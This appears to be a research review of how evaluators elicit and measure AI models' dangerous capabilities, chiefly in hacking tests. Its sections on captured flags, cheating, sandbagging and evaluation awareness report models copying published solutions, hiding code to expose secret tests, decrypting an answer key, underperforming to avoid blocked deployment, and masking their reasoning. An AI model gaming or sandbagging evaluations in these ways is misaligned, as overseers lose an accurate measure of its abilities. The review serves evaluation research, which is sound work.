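| Plans by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Much shorter time limit for each command | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Older method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and actions | 71 |

Apart from using the weaker model, changing the format of the commands reduced performance the most. With the older method, the scaffold could misinterpret the model's intended action, much as marking software can reject a correct answer. The differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

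The losses add up to 23 tasks, excluding the switch to a weaker model. The total improvement over the basic scaffold with ten attempts was 38 tasks. The rest probably came from parts that Turtayev and colleagues did not remove in this experiment, including the fuller history and the written reasoning, which they considered their most important improvement. Some parts may also have compensated for others, so that removing one lowered the score only slightly.

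The final agent also had custom instructions, but it was not tested without them, so their contribution is unknown. Asking for reasoning before each action is partly a matter of wording, and it works much like "Let's think step by step". It made a big difference to GPT-4o's performance in 2024. The step-by-step prompts in the joint exercise produced no similar gain, possibly because Models E and F already reasoned in the standard setup.

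In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a model better tools and a searchable collection of hacking knowledge, which raised the number of InterCode tasks it solved from 39 to 73 out of 100. An attacker could do this too, so the higher score is relevant to risk. But it measures the model together with a reference library, and some of the gain may come from knowledge the model did not have.

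### What an attacker could do with a small budget

Researchers led by a team at Princeton avoided this ambiguity by allowing no outside help. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent using only the model itself and a limited amount of computing. They tested five methods:

- giving the agent more attempts
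- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failed attempt
- training the model on its own successful solutions
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

Eight hours on one H100, a chip for AI work, were enough to raise the success rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, by more than 40% on 36 InterCode tasks. The increase is relative, meaning that a model that had solved 15 of the tasks would solve 21 after a 40% improvement. Only one of the five methods changes the instructions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of wording.

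When the model rewrites its instructions, its input includes the record of the latest failure and all its earlier rewrites. The new prompt can therefore address a specific mistake, while a folk phrase would be the same for every task. This method suits hacking because it is usually clear at once whether an attack has worked, so the agent can keep the changes that helped without a person judging the result.

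More attempts helped as well, with diminishing returns. To estimate pass@k, Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times by default. If c of those runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A task with two successes has a pass@1 of 17% and a pass@5 of 68%. A tester who tried such a task once would most likely record a failure.

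Over a whole set of tasks, pass@k often follows a curve of roughly the form

exp(−a × k^(−b))

with positive a and b. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 37% for one attempt, 61% for four, 78% for 16 and 88% for 64. Each fourfold increase in attempts buys less than the one before.

Some real targets don't allow many attempts. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several wrong guesses, and the attacker can't reset it as they could a program on their own computer. They would have to do the training and redesign beforehand, on a copy or on similar systems. The gain from repeated attempts in a test is therefore a poor guide to how an attack on such a target would go.

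Wei and colleagues compared their approach with seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the UK and US institutes' tests of o1. Several of these varied the number of attempts or steps, but none involved repeatedly rewriting the prompt, repeatedly redesigning the workflow or training the model on its own successes. They covered the cheapest methods but left out others that a determined attacker could afford.

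Even the settings that control how a model generates text may need tuning. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) varied three of them on 50 hacking challenges, using D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner directs several specialised agents. They tried six temperatures, three limits on reply length, and eight values of top-p, which excludes unlikely words. With the default settings, scores ranged from 8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

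Tuning these settings can inflate a score by chance, just as picking the best of many prompts can. Varying them one at a time gives 15 combinations. If a model were expected to solve half of the 50 tasks with each combination, the best result would be up to 12 points too high on average. Models E and F also responded so differently to temperature that a tester would have to repeat the search for each model.

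### Tests of autonomous work

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on tasks an agent must complete on its own. A few days of work on the scaffold raised the results sharply. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

By early 2026, METR had a different problem. The models had become too good for its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the human completion times for those were often guesses.

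An interval that wide could hide a large elicitation gap. If a better scaffold doubled the true time horizon from 12 hours to 24, both values would fall well inside the interval. When a model already solves nearly all of a test's tasks, a better setup also has little room to raise the score. Two scaffolds may then appear equally good even if one would do much better on harder tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).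 At that rate, a poor setup that halves a model's measured time horizon makes the model look four months less advanced than it is.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

It is harder to tell whether better elicitation would change these results. In a hacking test, an agent can try 20 approaches and keep the one that captures the flag, but if it produces 20 designs for an evaluation, someone has to read them all and decide which is best. The models may lack the judgment these tasks need, but the method that raised hacking scores so easily is also much less useful here.

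### Why biology may be different

Many biology tests have the same problem. Without a laboratory, a language model can't check its answer to a question about a failed virology experiment. If it gives the right answer once in ten attempts, a user with no answer key won't know which answer to trust. Counting the question as solved because one of the ten attempts was right would overstate how much the model helps that user.

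The hacking results therefore don't give a reliable estimate of the gap in biology. The closest evidence on prompt wording comes from the GPQA experiments described earlier, whose hard science questions include biology. Expert personas had no reliable benefit in those experiments, but that result doesn't show how much a model would gain from better tools or more attempts on a long biological task.

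### Flags captured without the intended attack

A hacking score can also be too high. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges from InterCode, Cybench and two other benchmarks to check how the models had obtained their flags. Two AI judges searched the record of each run for an attack on the target before the flag first appeared. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine.

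The models recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the record contained a working attack. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning, and people confirmed that the derivation was sound. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

Counting only the working attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 points and changed their ranking. That standard seems too strict for a test of ability, because a model that correctly derives a flag in its reasoning has also shown skill. The 16.2% of solves that were unsupported is a better estimate of the share that were not earned. That figure ranged from 8.6% on the small CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench.

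In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed somewhere in the test environment, while only 17 involved recalling it or looking it up. Finding an exposed flag is poor evidence that a model can break into a system that hides it, though a real attacker would also take a password left in plain view.

In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target. It searched the web, found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. In an InterCode run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the file it was meant to analyse. It wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the flag anyway.

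Both runs began with a connection failure, one of the faults that may have lowered scores in the joint exercise. In that exercise, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed runs on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. The same fault can make a score too low if the model gives up or too high if it finds the answer elsewhere, and in either case the score is a poor measure of the model's ability to carry out the attack.

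Better tools can make shortcuts easier to find, which complicates comparisons between setups. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, but the agent got several of its flags from published solutions. Part of an apparent elicitation gap may therefore come from access to the answers.

In 2024, Palisade's team suspected that part of the benchmark was in the models' training data, after an agent using an older model submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine of the 85 right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, and the team thought those tasks might just be easy. Despite their suspicion, they believed most of their improvement was real.

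A rough calculation supports them. For the typical model that Milner and colleagues tested, 64% of the flags recovered on InterCode came from a demonstrated attack. If the same were true of the 81 tasks that Palisade's agent solved, it would have solved about 52 through a demonstrated attack. That is still twice the 26 that GPT-4o solved with the basic scaffold, even if all 26 are counted.

Shortcuts also affect tests of autonomous work. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR also used the review to look for signs of deliberate underperformance, which it judged unlikely. Reading the record of a run can therefore help a tester catch both kinds of error, which a score alone would hide. Simple keyword searches are not enough, however. Milner and colleagues tried one on the command that first revealed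 the flag, and it marked genuine and unsupported solves about equally often.

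## Can prompting bring out an ability that a model withholds?

A prompt can bring out an ability that a model withholds, at least when another prompt caused the withholding. In one experiment, researchers told a model to do badly on a test, and a short addition to the prompt recovered 83% of the accuracy the model had lost. If the model learned during training to withhold the ability, the right words may be as hard to guess as a password, and fine-tuning is more likely to work. A prompt can also raise a model's score on a dangerous capability evaluation by making the model more willing to try, without changing what it can do.

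### Willingness and ability

If a tester marks refusals as failures, the score is the product of two quantities:

score = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A model's expected score is the chance that it attempts a task, P(attempt), multiplied by the chance that it succeeds once it tries, P(success | attempt). A model that attempts half its tasks and solves 60% of those scores 30%. Without refusals it would score 60%, if the tasks it refused are as hard as the rest. A tester who found a prompt that stopped the refusals would see the score double, and might wrongly conclude that the prompt had made the model better at hacking.

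The refused tasks may well be harder, because the requests that look most dangerous are often the most ambitious. If the model could solve only 20% of them, its score without refusals would be

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

The same arithmetic applies to the laboratory test on which Astra's score depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60, so Astra must have refused 16. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%, which is above the 80% threshold. To reach the threshold on the whole test, it would have had to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly. That seems likely given its score on the rest, but the refused questions may have been the hardest.

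GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every Cybench run it attempted, so its low score is due entirely to refusals. But it attempted only 11 runs, which leaves a lot of doubt about whether it could have completed the ones it refused. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed 11 times in a row about one time in twenty.

Wording can change how often a model refuses, as the "Safety Monitor" persona did. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes about 32,000 runs on six models. Signs in the prompt that the request was part of an evaluation predicted shifts in refusals more reliably than mentions of a test in the model's reasoning did. But no single added clause had a significant effect once the author corrected for the number of clauses tried. The results are correlational, so they don't establish that the cues caused the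 shifts.

### What helpful-only models fix

Helpful-only models remove most of this problem by bringing P(attempt) close to 1. A tester doesn't have to search for a wording the model will accept or guess how it would have done on tasks it refused.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can also add separate programs, called classifiers, that watch for dangerous exchanges and block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that run the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with extra safeguards, and Mythos to approved users with fewer. When Fable's classifiers flag a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can take over. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, says Fable therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A tester who used Fable for these tasks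 would have measured mostly the older model.

Evaluators usually avoid this mistake. Their standard practice is to run cyber evaluations without the released models' safeguards, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also gave outside evaluators versions trained to refuse harmful requests, versions without that training, or both. When evaluators test both, the difference in scores shows how much ability the refusals hide.

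A helpful-only model can still fail because of a vague instruction or a missing tool. It is also a separate version of the model, so if the developer splits it off before training ends, it may lack skills that the released model learns later. It can also accept a task and then do it badly on purpose. In that case P(attempt) is 1, and withholding the ability lowers P(success | attempt), so the failure looks exactly like incompetence.

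Even a high score from a helpful-only model may not settle the safety decision. Anthropic ran one on a test of influence campaigns, in which the model tries to manipulate simulated people. It scored within the range for Tier 2, Anthropic's higher level of concern for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model came close to the top of the test's scale and the targets weren't human. The commentary objects that a company in this position should treat the model as Tier 2 until it can show otherwise. Reaching the top of the scale is a strange reason to doubt a high score, since it means only that the test can't measure anything higher. Anthropic's point about simulated targets is stronger, because success at manipulating a model might not carry over to people.

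### Abilities hidden behind a password

To test how well a method uncovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained a password and from a much weaker model when it didn't.

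For programming, the researchers used a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. They trained it to imitate the poor code of Pythia-1B, a far smaller model, unless it saw the password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning the model without the password. They repeated this for mathematics, for MMLU, and for critiques, in which the model explains what is wrong with a piece of code.

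| What the researchers trained with | How much ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good example answers to tasks with long answers | Most of it, often from a single example |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Most of it, from a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a mediocre model, Llama 7B | Often far from all of it, however many examples they used |
| No good examples, only a way to tell right answers from wrong | Most of it for programming and critiques, much less for mathematics |

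One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. MMLU probably needed more examples because each answer is only a choice among options, which gives the model much less to learn from than a page of code.

The last method in the table is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This only works if some of the answers are right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves a problem, so there was little to reward.

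Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. But it worked poorly when the examples came from a kind of task the researchers had never locked. So if a model withheld its ability only on dangerous tasks, fine-tuning it on harmless ones might not bring the ability out.

The quality of the examples matters for real safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Their results with Llama 7B suggest that weaker examples can leave much of the ability hidden. Nobody can supply better examples if the model is more skilled than every available expert.

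To define what counts as hidden, they said that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French as a professional would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. The searchable hacking library that Ji and colleagues gave their agent is closer to the dictionary, though an attacker could also use such a library.

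### From planted cases to natural ones

Experiments with password-locked models show that an ordinary prompt can miss a large ability that a little training will uncover. They are much weaker evidence of how well clever prompting works, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locks against it. A prompt that unlocked one of these models might fail on a model with a stronger lock.

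Hidden abilities that arise naturally may also be harder to find. A password lock is a simple rule, but whether a real model withholds an ability might depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour directly before hiding it, which probably made it easier to recover. Their locked models still gave an occasional good answer for reinforcement learning to build on, while a real model might never give one.

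One experiment tested part of this worry with very small models that learned simple chains of functions. Some learned the skill and then the lock, as in the main experiments, while others had the lock from the beginning of training. The models with the early lock needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. It is reassuring that all of them eventually unlocked, but they were far smaller than Claude or GPT.

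Natural cases are probably harder than planted ones, so a method that fails on a planted case deserves little trust on a natural one. For the same reason, success on a planted case is weaker evidence than failure. A later section considers whether fine-tuning can support an upper bound on what a model can do.

### When a prompt does the hiding

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test, and the easiest way to study this is to tell it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal MMLU scores and then asked them to aim for specific lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. This makes sense, since a model has to be able to answer many of the questions and keep a rough count to hit a target. The low-knowledge personas discussed earlier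 lowered scores more crudely.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tested whether they could reverse the effect. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when they instructed it to underperform. They then tried to undo the loss in three ways:

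- adding a short text to the prompt that presented the situation as real use
- steering the model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs, in directions taken from linear probes (simple detectors that tell test prompts from real ones)
- steering it with features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have matched to concepts

The added text recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, which works out to a score of about 51%. Steering with features recovered at most 25%, and steering with the probes recovered less than 5%.

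That is a large recovery for a short piece of text, but it comes from an easy case. The model was following a written instruction to underperform, and the short text gave it a reason to ignore that instruction. A model that learned to sandbag in training might not respond to such text at all.

The steering results also suggest that some of the recovery had little to do with the concepts the features represent. A feature for Japanese emoticons and cutesy expressions recovered about 22% of the lost accuracy, nearly as much as the best feature, while a feature for achieving the best performance had no significant effect. Almost any disturbance may have weakened the instruction a little, and a tester who had tried only the emoticon feature might have mistakenly credited the recovery to emoticons.

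*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used an automated search to find contexts that made models do worse. These contexts lowered scores much more than any single hand-written prompt, and those tuned on simple arithmetic also worked on complex reasoning tasks. The search that produced "Take a deep breath" had the opposite aim of raising scores. A developer who wanted a low danger score could misuse a search for prompts that lower scores, which is one reason for an outside evaluator to choose the prompts.

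### Scores below chance

A test score alone sometimes reveals sandbagging. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and will get 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A model that scores well below chance must be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect people who fake memory problems.

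The Llama model in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues would have failed this check. Guessing on 1,000 four-option questions gives an average score of 25% with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so the model's 15.6% was almost seven standard deviations below chance. An evaluator who saw only that score could have concluded that the model was withholding an ability.

However, the check missed the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. When told to underperform, they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks B scores about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers, so the evaluator would have to look at the pattern of letters rather than the total score. A more capable model that aimed for exactly 25% and varied its letters would pass both checks.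 On hacking tasks, a model can't score below chance, because random guessing will never find the flag.

### Underperformance that nobody requested

Whether models sandbag without an instruction matters more for safety tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes a question-and-answer test that gives the model no goal but lets it learn that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. OpenAI's o3 sandbagged in 1.7% of samples at the end of capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. The released o3 did so in 10.8%.

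If that happened in a real evaluation, the score would fall only modestly. A model that would otherwise score 60% and deliberately failed 10.8% of its questions would score about 53.5%. Many of the scaffold effects described earlier are larger. But the loss could put a model below a threshold it would otherwise have reached, and the share might not stay near a tenth in a stronger model.

The prompt in this test gave the model a motive to underperform, though it didn't tell the model to do so. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment, the model's reasoning about the evaluation no longer increased during training. A tester can leave such consequences out of the prompt, but that may not be enough, since companies publish their thresholds and a model may have read about them.

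Evidence from later models is mixed. The evaluation firm Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark sandbagged to preserve its deployment, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside the company had found no sandbagging. That monitoring covered ordinary work, where a model has less reason to hide its skill than in a test of dangerous ability. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

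*Propensities Please* (2026) sets out a cleaner way to measure the behaviour. The model gets harmless questions, sometimes alone and sometimes with a note that they belong to a dangerous capability evaluation. Further training on invented documents can make the note more believable. Because the questions are the same either way, any drop in the score must come from the note. But the system prompt tells the model to underperform covertly on dangerous tests, so the design measures whether the model can carry out such a plan, not whether it would come up with one.

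### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It gives testers another reason to distrust prompting advice from ordinary use, because the same prompt may work differently once the model recognises a test.

A model that recognises a test can score higher or lower as a result. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, lowers the score. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026), Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answer key, which inflates a score. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply with harmful requests more readily if it detects a test and real consequences seem absent, which would raise P(attempt) above its level in real use.

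Whether a model recognizes a test may matter less than what it thinks the test is for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six responded worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly.

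Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its results substantially, and a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. These were tests of judgment, but the same could happen in a test of ability. A model that mistakes a hacking task for a test of restraint may hold back, much as some models did badly on Meta's buffer overflow tests until Glazunov and Brand told them the goal.

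An informal experiment from the following week seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The task offered a tempting way to cheat. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

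The two results may be compatible, because the line states a purpose, measuring behaviour, as well as announcing a benchmark, and so resembles the prompts that did change results for Hsu and Arnesen. Testing a version that mentioned only the benchmark would help show whether the purpose or the benchmark caused the effect. The same sentence had little effect on an almost identical model, so testers can't assume that such a phrase will work the same way on the next release.

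### How much does awareness change?

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that they are again the same underlying model with different safeguards. The Mythos 5.2 system card includes a measure of evaluation awareness from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made.

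| Model | Share of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the system card for including almost nothing about the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, by Anthropic's definition, but a reader can't tell whether those choices became safer, more dangerous or just different. The 43% comes from an audit of behaviour, so it doesn't mean that awareness distorted 43% of the results in tests of dangerous ability.

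Anthropic has measured the effect in an earlier model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Opus 4.6, which reports that suppressing one internal sign of test awareness led to moderate increases in misaligned behaviour. The model had therefore been behaving somewhat better because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research had early access to the same model and saw so much test awareness in its reasoning that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason.

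An equivalent experiment on ability would suppress the signs of awareness during a hacking or biology test and see whether the score rises. Evidence from OpenAI gives some reason to expect a small effect, at least in older models. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the same share in capability tests stayed at zero. But o3 also came to reason more about how tests were graded, including capability tests, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

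Testers can also make the test look more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, to a model before its release. This method suits studies of ordinary behaviour better than tests of dangerous ability, because very few real users ask a chatbot to break into a well-protected system.

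## How can evaluators replace prompt craft with a repeatable procedure?

A prompt that suits one model may fail with another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a test of ability fair. Evaluators can instead use the same procedure for every model to search for a good prompt, handle failed runs and record what they tried. METR, AISI and an international network of government institutes have published guidance on how to do this. None of this guidance reports how much of the elicitation gap the procedure closes.

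### What to hold constant

*Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, recommends scoring every model the same way. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. The guide allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each one can do, because a tester learns little about a model's ability from a prompt that works badly on it. The comparison can still be fair if the tester puts the same effort into finding each model's prompt.

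OpenAI advises evaluators to choose a scaffold that suits the claim they want to make. To claim to have measured a model's ability under strong elicitation, they need the strongest credible setup. OpenAI's example is a scaffold that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions. It may let a model finish a long task that the model would never finish in a simpler scaffold.

### METR's three kinds of failure

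METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are still a standard reference. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all that work. For example, an attacker might fine-tune a stolen model, or one of many users might find a clever prompt. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test.

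The procedure has six steps:

1. Give the model basic elicitation. This includes training in following instructions and using tools, room to reason, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window.
2. Run it on a development set, which is a group of practice tasks, and read the failed runs.
3. Sort the failures by kind, fix what can be fixed, and repeat.
4. Run the model on a separate test set, repairing only the failures that the rules allow.
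5. Check the results for red flags.
6. Write a report and sign a statement about any easy gains that remain.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples include refusals, software bugs, and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct such a failure. It also tends to recur in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard a task is.

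METR calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix. For example, the model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from much earlier in the run. The name is a little misleading, because nobody knows whether more elicitation would help in these cases.

A tradeoff is a failure that an evaluator could easily fix for one group of tasks, but only with a change that might worsen results on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes some tasks. Telling it to hurry would help on those tasks but might cause careless mistakes on others.

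Evaluators can use these definitions to judge prompting advice. A failure is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt fixes it. METR's examples of such text are the current date and an explanation of how the tools work. If a hint helps with only one task, METR counts the failure as real. The sentence that Glazunov and Brand added to Meta's buffer overflow prompt fixed a spurious failure, because the original instructions had left out the goal. An evaluator can test a phrase from social media the same way, provided they try it on the development set first.

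Evaluators keep working on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important causes.

On the test set, evaluators do not correct real failures. For a spurious failure, they can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs the same way, or try to fix them on the development set and accept whatever failures remain on the test set.

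### Ten failed runs

Suppose a model attempts 20 hacking tasks in the test set, once each, and solves ten. The evaluators read the ten failed runs and sort them.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The model refused the task | Spurious |
| The scaffold cut off the end of the instructions | Spurious |
| The scoring software rejected a correct flag | Spurious |
| The model described an attack and left the user to carry it out | Spurious |
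| The model checked every step and ran out of tokens | Tradeoff |
| The browser tool didn't show a vital part of one unusual web page | Tradeoff |
| The model dropped a good approach too early | Tradeoff |
| The model misunderstood an encryption method | Real |
| The model forgot a password it had found earlier | Real |
| The model lacked a fact that only this task required | Real |

Without corrections, the score is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If the evaluators count the four spurious failures as successes, it rises to 70%. They could instead repair the faults and rerun three of the four tasks, since the fourth already produced a correct flag. If two of the three succeed, the score is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

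If the evaluators decided during development to patch tradeoff failures, and now count the three tradeoffs as successes, the score rises to 17 out of 20, or 85%. So METR's rules allow a score of 65%, 70% or 85% for the same ten failures. With a threshold of 75%, the verdict would depend on how the evaluators treat tradeoffs, so they have to settle this before they see the test results.

Rerunning the tasks gives better evidence than counting failures as successes, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Reruns raise the score slightly through luck, since evaluators rerun only the failed tasks, but a safety test can tolerate a small overestimate.

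### Red flags and a signed statement

This sorting gives evaluators room to manipulate the result, so METR says that evaluators' choices about which runs to repair should never lower the total score. Every failed run needs a written explanation so that a third party can check the sorting from the records.

Scores can also show red flags. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, the instructions may have two plausible readings, or the software may be crashing.

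Evaluators also have to sort successes, because some may come from cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold, and it believes the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If two of the ten original successes in the example above came from cheating, counting them as failures would lower the score from 65% to 55%.

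The guidelines make it harder to throw out a success than to repair a failure. Evaluators should alter and rerun a task that looks too easy only if they find a clear bug, or if people who retry the task find it much easier than before. They should exclude a task as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution, and not just because the score is surprisingly high.

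At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added for future improvements is large enough. They don't have to rule out every possible improvement. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week.

METR proposes two ways to check directly whether the procedure narrows the elicitation gap. A second team could try to beat the score, or the evaluators could run the whole procedure on a password-locked model. If the procedure works, the locked model should score as well as the unlocked one. But METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described them as informed guesses.

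### Recording what didn't work

AISI standardised its elicitation experiments in 2025. Its researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They report both negative and positive results to colleagues.

Prompting lore usually lacks a baseline and a record of failures. If a team tries 20 useless phrases, about one will seem to make a significant difference by luck. A colleague who hears only about that phrase may pass it on as good advice, without seeing from the other results that it was probably luck.

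AISI's checklist also has a less scientific part, which requires researchers to find and fix gross failures, give the model suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, including asking for step-by-step reasoning. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has set up a working group to develop them. Two teams could follow the checklist and still write different prompts. It's hard to tell how much their results would still differ, because AISI's description of the protocol doesn't include scores from before and after it was introduced.

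### Splitting a small set of tasks

AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing, and the network recommends dividing tasks into three groups. The tester explores by hand with two to five tasks, tunes the prompt and settings on 70% to 80% of the full set, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The network calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

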